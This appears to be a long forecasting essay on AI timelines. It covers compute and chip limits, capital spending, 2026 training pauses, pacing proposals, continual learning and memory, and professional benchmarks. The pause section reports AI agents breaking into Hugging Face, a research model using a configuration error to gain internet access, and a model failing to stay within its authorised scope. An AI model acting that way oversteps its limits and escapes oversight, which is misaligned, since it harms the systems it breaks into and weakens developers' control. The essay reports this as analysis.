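| Total installed AI chip capacity | 2.3 times | |
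| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | 1.9 times | about $200 billion |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1 times | about 10 gigawatts |
| Electricity for all AI | 1.6 times | 1.2% of world demand |

A FLOP is one basic calculation. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025, and would have taken the largest cluster of 2020 more than 3,000 years.

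Training compute can't keep growing 4.5-fold a year for long while chip capacity grows only 2.3-fold. In 2025 a frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips while it lasted. If both growth rates hold and runs don't get longer, the largest run of 2030 would occupy about 70% of the world's AI chips, and no single company is likely to own that many. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, estimates that total AI compute is growing threefold a year. At that rate the share in 2030 would be about 19%, which is still large but more plausible.

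Companies also need compute for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models. Epoch AI doesn't expect inference to crowd out training, because each can partly replace the other. In its example, a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times more training lets the model do the same work with a tenth of the inference, the company can use 10 units for each and cut its total from 101 to 20. A company that wants the most from its chips therefore tends to split them fairly evenly between training and inference.

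There should be enough compute to run AI workers if anyone can build them. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a virtual worker needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a workforce equal to a tenth of the world's population would need about 10²³. Nvidia's chips alone should provide 2.6 times that by 2030.

Data looks like a smaller problem than it did a few years ago. Language models' training sets have grown 2.7 times a year and could use up the public stock of human-written text before 2027, but images, audio and video might enlarge that stock tenfold. Models can also generate their own training material in fields where a program can check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek is thought to have turned tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of worked reasoning. This method works best for mathematics and code, and nobody knows how much it helps with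 work that is hard to check. That uncertainty matters more for expert-level work than for self-improvement.

Epoch AI also calculates that if AI's electricity use doubled every year, it would reach 640 terawatt-hours, or 2.4% of world demand. That estimate is probably too low on its own assumptions, because seven annual doublings from the starting figure of 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 would give 1,280, or nearly 5%.

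### Spending and power in 2026

The money for a $200 billion cluster, which seemed extravagant in 2025, appears to be available a year later. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year total $720–740 billion, including $220 billion from Amazon. SpaceX intends to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. That would exceed the cost of Epoch AI's 2030 cluster three years early, though the money may pay for several clusters and much of the capacity may go to inference.

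The companies are finding this harder to pay for. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, and the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after the results, Finance.ua reports. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about 60% more than in 2026. Growth would slow even under this estimate, which is at the top of the range. The same companies, including Oracle but not SpaceX, issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months.

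Revenue may close the gap. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI revenue at about $100 billion a year and its growth in 2026 at 5.5-fold a year. Even threefold annual growth would bring revenue to about $8 trillion in four years. But AI would have to do a large share of all office work to earn that much, so a forecaster who uses this revenue to justify the investment is assuming much of what the investment is meant to achieve.

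The power capacity of the largest sites is roughly on Epoch AI's trend line. Its September 2026 ranking of data centres put Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest site's capacity grew 2.1 times a year from that level, it would reach 10 gigawatts in late 2029, more than all but the largest power plants produce. Companies can avoid needing such a site by spreading a training run over several locations, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, and they can build gas or solar plants that bypass the grid. But Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

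### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers also find ways to get the same result from less compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in training compute, this means "effective compute" grows about twelvefold a year.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely because they depend on what the researcher holds constant. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, and DeepSeek-V3's, nearly two years later, cost about $6 million, which suggests a gain of about 2.6 times a year. The true gain would be smaller after accounting for cheaper chips, but larger after accounting for DeepSeek-V3 being the better model. Prices to customers fell more than tenfold, partly because DeepSeek accepted a lower profit margin.

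The choice of test can affect an efficiency estimate even more. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, which scored 70%. The older methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach that score, if they could have reached it at all, so an estimate of the efficiency gain based on this test would be huge. It would also leave out the extra compute that o1 uses for reasoning before it answers.

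If most progress comes from better algorithms, a shortage of chips does less damage, provided that researchers can find those algorithms without ever larger experiments. Epoch AI sees some evidence that they can't, and names this as a key uncertainty in its whole projection. (The same question decides how far compute would limit self-improvement.)

### Why progress might slow around 2030

80,000 Hours argues that AI will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or slow down significantly, because the inputs can't keep growing at their present rates.

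Chips are the main constraint. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. For years AI could take a growing share of TSMC's most advanced production from mobile phones, but that share is now around half. After one more doubling, AI chip production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which might support growth in world chip output of only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, AI compute would then multiply by about 1.5 each year instead of by three or more. In the United States, AI chips could use 4% of electricity by 2028, and another tenfold expansion would bring that to 40%. The supply of researchers is also limited. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no field can keep multiplying its workforce by ten every four years.

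If compute growth fell from 4 times a year to 1.5 times, two years of progress would take between three and seven years, which is close to the range that 80,000 Hours gives. This estimate assumes that ability rises by equal steps each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor. If efficiency still improved threefold a year, progress would run at about 60% of its old speed. If efficiency slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, because researchers had less compute for experiments, progress would run at about 30%.

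Chip limits hardly affect the fastest projections. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 50% time horizon of a working year arrives in spring 2028, before those limits take effect. With a doubling time of seven months, it arrives in spring 2030. If progress slows at the start of 2029, that later date moves to early 2031 in the milder case and spring 2033 in the harsher one. A slowdown therefore widens the gap between projections based on the recent trend and those based on the longer one.

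"By 2030 or much later" is too stark a summary, though, because 80,000 Hours itself gives very roughly a 40% chance to transformative AI arriving within the next few years and another 30% to its arriving after that but before 2036. The argument doesn't imply that progress would stop. The limit on chip supply could also ease if suppliers received enough money. TSMC invested only $150 billion over five years, less than its four biggest indirect customers spent on data centres in a single quarter of 2026. But new factories and lithography machines take years to build, so the investment would have to come well before the shortage.

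The slowdown might also come earlier. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This is plausible partly because reinforcement learning already takes more than half of training compute, so companies can't repeat the boost they got from shifting compute to it. 80,000 Hours replies to such worries that researchers have found a new source of improvement every year or two, just as an old one faded. Progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, supports this reply a little. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours author predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had saturated the test by September 2026. However, programs can check the answers in mathematics, and this result does not show that the next source of improvement will arrive on time.

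### What a pause does to a date

Most short forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but companies briefly did in 2026. On 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI announced that it had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI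 had used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments and fixed the holes they found.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Shelving a release delays customers' access, but the model still exists and the company may still use it for research, so the delay doesn't change the date of milestones that count what exists inside a laboratory.

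Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and it may wait longer if its security isn't ready. Smaller research runs continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either date. The blogger still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

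The effect of a pause on a date depends on how much progress continues meanwhile:

delay = length of pause × (1 − share of normal progress that continues)

For a 50% time horizon of a working year, due in spring 2028 on the 3.6-month trend, this gives:

| Pause | All progress stops | Half of progress continues |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | autumn 2028 | summer 2028 |
| Two years | spring 2030 | spring 2029 |

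By this measure the pauses of 2026 were tiny. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, time horizons would afterwards be about 23% shorter than otherwise, a difference far smaller than METR's margin of error. A pause at one company delays the date when the industry first reaches a milestone only if that company would have reached it first.

A long pause could delay progress by less or more than its own length. If chip production continued at its present pace, companies would have about nine times as much compute after two years and could make up some of the lost time quickly. If the pause scared investors into no longer paying for data centres, the delay would outlast the pause. Forecasters can allow for a pause without predicting one. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a complete two-year stop before a milestone should add about seven months to its average date. Sarma and colleagues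 recommend conditional forecasts, which would account for pauses by giving separate dates for different policies.

### The dispute over pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but does not ask for a slowdown now. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

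On 30 November Amodei followed with proposals for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the two measures that would affect timing most:

- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
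- Regulators could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but proposes no values for the thresholds.

The waiting period would do little to slow a trend driven by chips and human researchers, because the researchers could keep working with the previous model. It would matter much more if each model were building the next within a few months. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day waiting period.

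The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that would ruin makers of small custom models. Amodei answers that the law should cover only companies at or near the frontier. By 2 December the United States had no new law, only a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September.

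The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei asks for too little. He describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. It would have the country resume only if the talks fail, and then as slowly as it can without losing to China.

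## Persistent memory and learning after training

More compute and better training improve the next model, but not the copies already in use. A language model's weights, the billions of internal parameters that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends, and the company runs identical copies for its customers. A conversation adds text only to the context window, which the software clears afterwards, so the next conversation starts from the same weights. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep old knowledge but form no new lasting memories. If a chatbot greets a returning user by name, the software around it has saved the name and pasted it into the new context.

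The word "memory" covers several abilities, and AI systems are much further along with some than with others. The easiest is recalling facts, such as which customer wants paper invoices. Following a long project is harder, because the system has to keep track of what it has tried, what people have decided and what remains to be done. A third ability is getting better at a job, which means using experience from earlier tasks to do new ones better, as an employee does after six months. Of the three, only this one counts as continual learning, provided the system keeps its old skills.

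*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of this ability, puts the ways of learning into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the harness saves outside them, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that uses e to update the system. A system can learn by changing θ, s or both. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork rely on s, in the form of saved memories and reusable instructions.

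### Keeping memory outside the weights

The simplest method is to keep the exact text of the whole history in the context window. At every step, the model weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance to what it writes next. Models have become good at finding details in long contexts. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on an OpenAI test that hides eight items in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% on texts of up to a million tokens.

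A context window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words. An assistant that took in meetings, email and documents at the pace of continuous speech, about 12,000 tokens an hour, would fill it in ten working days. Six months would take about 12 million tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, and at that rate a twelvefold increase would take about nine months. But in the standard design, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the length, so a text twelve times as long needs 144 times as many. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes very long windows as an inefficient substitute for memory that fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

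A harness can also shorten the history. Truncation deletes the oldest text, while compaction has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. In compaction, the model must predict which details will matter later, so the summary can omit something important. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often reverse an improvement he and the agent had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

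External notes can last much longer. The harness saves them in files or a database and searches for relevant ones to load when a new task arrives. Storage is cheap and practically unlimited, but the method can fail at every step. The model may not write the note, the search may miss it because the new task uses different words, or the model may apply it where it doesn't belong. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay optimistic about this approach, gives the example of Kimi K2.5, which keeps bringing up irrelevant notes that Claude ignores.

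### Changing the weights, and what it can damage

In periodic fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good work and train the model further on them, perhaps every week. This stores a lesson as small changes to many weights. The model doesn't have to look the lesson up, because the changed weights affect everything it writes. A variant that needs less computation leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for one customer or purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an adapter that keeps adjusting to new experience could serve as long-term memory.

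The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. It happens because each weight contributes to many skills at once. For example, training on a firm's invoices moves the weights in whatever direction reduces errors on invoices, even if that makes the model's French or arithmetic worse. Researchers described the problem in 1989, and it is one reason companies retrain their models carefully and infrequently.

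IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies into three kinds. Replay mixes old material into the new training. Dynamic architectures add new weights for new skills. Regularisation limits how far important weights can move, and its best-known form is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It trains the model to minimise

error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

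where θᵢ* is the value of a weight before the new training, Fᵢ is its estimated importance for the old skills, and λ sets the strength of the protection. A weight with a high Fᵢ hardly moves. The price is slower learning, and it rises with each round, since more and more of the weights become important to something.

Other methods update weights while the model is in use. Test-time training builds a small exercise from the text that has just come in, such as predicting its next word, and corrects the weights a little:

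new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error

The gradient measures how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the correction. Updating the weights this way counts as continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes for later tasks.

Google's Titans designs add long-term memory modules to a network. Its Nested Learning method treats the whole network as a set of learning problems, with parts that update at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the immediate context, slower parts learn stable patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. Google built a prototype, Hope, on this principle. According to IBM, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, and did well at finding facts in long texts. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer, said these results don't resolve forgetting, and that customers trust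 fixed weights because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today".

Self-adapting models do some of the work of a human trainer by writing their own training examples from new material and then training on them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning Bench* that researchers usually judge such methods by how well a model predicts text, absorbs inserted facts or handles a new task with prepared training data. Good results on these tests don't establish that the model would improve over months of ordinary work.

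### Six months in one firm

Suppose a heating installation firm drafts its quotations with an AI assistant that saves notes. In the first week, the manager corrects a draft, and the assistant saves a rule that hospitals want delivery priced separately, which it applies from then on. In the third month, the firm changes its supplier. The notes now contain two sets of prices, and unless the assistant deletes the old set, a search may return either. By the sixth month, the notes contain every rule that anyone has stated. But the firm's best estimator can tell from a building's drawings that a job will overrun, and can't fully explain how. The notes contain no rule for predicting this, although they may contain past cases from which someone could infer one.

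In the version with weight updates, a developer trains the firm's adapter every Friday on the corrected quotations and the costs of finished jobs. After six months the drafts have the right tone, and the estimates for awkward buildings have gradually risen without anyone stating a rule. However, ten quotations a day produce only about 1,250 examples in that time, and the final costs of many jobs arrive too late to be useful. The old supplier's prices are now spread over thousands of weights, where nobody can find and delete them. One bad update could also make the assistant worse at something unrelated, such as answering complaints.

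When the vendor releases a better model, the firm can give it the existing notes on the first day, but an adapter trained for the old model doesn't fit the new one, so the developer has to train another. Vendors released new models every few months in 2026, so this retraining adds real work. A vendor could avoid it by training one shared model on all its customers' work, but that model might then reveal the firm's prices to a rival. A sensible design would keep facts in notes, where people can correct them, and use weight updates for skills that nobody can write down.

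### Forecasts of learning on the job

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company's model of January 2027 never finishes training. One of the scenario's authors explained in a June 2025 comment under Patel's essay that the company would add a round of fine-tuning every week, and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work. A more elegant method would replace this crude one by the middle of 2027. The author's own forecast was already later than the scenario's, with even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028.

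Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated the models "5/10" at tasks that should suit them, such as picking clips, but he complained that they stayed at that level. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written advice to the next. If AI progress stopped in 2025, he expected less than 25% of white-collar employment to disappear, because the models couldn't build up the context that makes an employee useful.

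For the same reason, Patel expected very rapid change later. Copies of a model that learns on the job could pool what they learn, so that one system would in effect practise every job in the economy. He expected a clumsy early version first, so the final step would not come as a surprise. Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that the companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a browser or Excel, which would make little sense if they were close to a model that could learn such things by itself. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, since a company might pay for specific skills to earn revenue while it works on a general learner.

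Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the gap is one of degree. On his account, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples for each lesson, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also thought that simple fine-tuning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that for many other tasks the models' main limit was something other than learning. Greenblatt expects companies to automate AI research fully before any system learns from experience as efficiently as the best people. This is partly because a system that learned as efficiently as a person, with as much compute as training runs will soon use, would immediately be far beyond human level. A human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, while training runs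 will soon take 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as much.

Patel was among several forecasters who revised their views in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Zvi, who writes an AI newsletter, describes Patel's revision and those of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano as moves towards shorter timelines. An earlier date for advanced AI is compatible with Patel's original argument, because automated researchers might be the ones to solve continual learning.

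Leaders at the AI companies have mostly been more optimistic than Patel, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. He didn't say what would count as "satisfying", so no result could clearly prove the forecast wrong, but the 2026 benchmarks give some indication of how accurate it has been.

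### What the memory tests have found

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage. That category gives 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. One example question is what happened in a film the user showed the model last weekend.

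A product that saves notes could answer some of those questions, so the score of zero depends on what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and external search "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. A customer who only wants the right answer may not mind such a workaround until it fails, as it may for the heating firm after a few months.

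The scoring system also makes the weakness look small, because a system with no long-term storage can still reach 90%. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scores the same results with methods that stop strengths from making up for gaps, including the geometric mean, which falls close to zero if any score is near zero. GPT-5's working memory scores of 100, 0, 25 and 50 have an ordinary average of 43.8 but a geometric mean of 1.9, after a small adjustment without which the zero score would make it zero. The geometric mean is the better guide for a job that needs all the abilities together, but it is too harsh if a person can cover for the missing one.

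Older memory benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval consist of questions about past conversations, so they mainly test recall. Asawa and colleagues designed their benchmark to detect improvement. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading conventions, such as listing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may use up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so remembering the conventions raises its score. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

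They run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question. The gain is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, gained 25.4% on this measure.

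| System | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 (automatic notes with search) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.6 |
| ACE (a playbook updated after each task) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |

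Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This holds in most of their comparisons, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain context produced practically equal gains. Systems kept early mistaken conclusions despite feedback that their answers were wrong, and they learned almost nothing from a set of medical studies, apparently because chance correlations misled them. The more expensive Opus 4.7 also gained less than Sonnet 4.6, although their margins of error overlap, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better learner. They did not test methods that update the model's weights.

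*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models in October 2026 on work closer to an office job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 occupational roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In the engineering example, the agent compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a bug, adapts a repair, checks security and writes a notice to customers, reusing its earlier findings. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the levels with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the levels under the same conditions.

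These scores are weaker evidence of learning than the benchmark's name suggests. An agent passes a level only if it satisfies every item on a checklist that averages about 27 items. Someone who got each item right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would have a 58% chance of passing any level they attempted. Because levels that an agent never reaches count as failed, that person would pass about 26% of all levels and finish about 7% of the tasks. The automatic grader disagreed with human graders on about 3% of items, enough to change some pass-or-fail results. After passing the first level, Opus 5 went on to pass each later level between 66% and 85% of the time, with no steady rise or fall. The agents carried their memories from one task to the next, but nobody tested them without those memories for comparison, so no one can tell how much of the score came from experience.

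However, the harness made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of the levels with a harness named Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with another, OpenClaw. Some of that gap may come from tools or planning, since the two harnesses differ in more than memory.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest evidence that memory outside a model's weights can matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player must work out the controls and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so slow trial and error scores poorly.

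ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model selects what to write in visible notes and carries them through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compact long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
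|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning generally helps a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly matters with the Provider Adapter harness, where even the lowest reasoning setting beats the best Standard result by 34 points. Much of the reasoning under the Standard harness apparently went into rediscovering what the model had already understood. On games the model solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

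OpenAI had found the same effect earlier with a weaker model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize has since run a similar comparison. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, against a listed score of 30.16%. That harness also lets the model run code and search files, so better memory can't explain the whole gain.

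Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence that a model with frozen weights can learn something new quickly and keep track of it. But it learns within a single game, where the rules are fixed and the harness can preserve the history. ARC Prize notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. An assistant in a firm has to retain what matters from thousands of unrelated episodes, and often nobody tells it whether it did well.

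### Are good notes and long contexts enough?

*When Memories Get Good* predicts that notes and long contexts will make a practical form of continual learning "quite useful over 2026 and 2027" without any theoretical breakthrough. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this for work whose history can be written down. Software fits best because the code, the tests and the reasons for past decisions can be kept in files. Much AI research can be recorded in the same way. A company that automates its own research can also train new models regularly and include last quarter's work in the training data. Self-improvement could therefore arrive while AI assistants in ordinary firms still learn poorly on the job.

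For other work, the results of Asawa and colleagues seriously challenge this view. The best system had its full history in the context window and still captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. A larger window or a better search would not have helped much, because the system had trouble drawing the right lesson from the record. Those models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, though, and progress since has been fast. On ARC-AGI-3's official harness, OpenAI's scores rose from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for Astra. If newer models have improved as much at drawing lessons from their own records, notes may be enough for more kinds of work than Patel expected. Skills that even people can't teach in writing, such as playing the saxophone, would be the last that models could learn this way.

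The milestone should therefore not require any particular mechanism. What counts is whether experience makes the system better at the job, and a fair test would put it to work in several occupations for six months and then give it new tasks. The system would pass if:

- it clearly beats a fresh copy of the same model that has only the documents a new employee would get;
- its improvement since the first week is about as large as that of a competent person who started at the same time;
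- it follows rules that changed along the way and has not become worse at its other skills;
- engineers did not build special training for each job.

Researchers already run smaller versions of the comparison with a fresh start. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents five streams of 100 related subtasks, both in sequence and independently, and measures the difference. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examines whether experience from one machine-learning project changes how an agent explores the next and what it achieves. Neither design lasts close to six months on a job. A system that started work in January 2027, the date in the *AI 2027* scenario, could not pass the full test before July.

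## Expert-level work in the professions

An AI system that learns on the job also has to be good at the job. Forecasters who speak of "expert-level" AI may mean that a system can answer questions only experts can answer, that it can complete a piece of professional work set in advance, or that it can hold an expert's job. These standards are far apart. By November 2026 the best models got almost full marks on some expert exams, and one of them matched paid freelancers on about two fifths of a set of real projects, but none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard it sets for employees. A forecast of "expert-level AI by 2028" may therefore have come true already or be years off, depending on the standard. (TED-AI is a higher bar still.)

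### Exam questions

Expert exams are easy to grade because each question has a short answer. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard for anyone outside their field. Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects, including ancient inscriptions and bird anatomy. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

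| Exam | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | 63.6% |

Only Humanity's Last Exam leaves the best models much room to improve, and it ranks them differently from the other two.

In an exam, somebody else has chosen the question, supplied what is needed to answer it and made sure that an answer exists. Solving open mathematical problems is a different achievement. Exams also rarely penalise guessing, which matters a great deal at work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than saying it doesn't know, when it can't give the right one. This rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra. That is a large improvement, but few clients would stay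 with a lawyer who bluffed half the time when they didn't know the answer.

### How GDPval judges a piece of work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of professional work products. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the largest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quotation from a price list. A task takes a professional seven hours on average.

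The judges are other professionals from the same occupation. A judge reads the request, compares the model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour. For each of the 220 tasks in the public part of the test, each model produced three versions, and three judges graded each version. The blinding wasn't perfect, because models have recognisable habits and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two human judges agreed only 71% of the time, so the verdicts depend considerably on taste.

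The usual headline figure adds wins and ties. In the original test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. At that rate of ties, a model exactly as good as the human experts would win 43% of comparisons and lose 43%, for a score of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, and the judges preferred its work more than twice as often as the expert's.

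GDPval covers only precisely specified work. The model gets one request with all the relevant files and submits its work once, without asking questions or receiving comments. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Models performed worse when given less context. Some failures were easy to fix. A general instruction to check the work thoroughly raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points and removed the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDF files.

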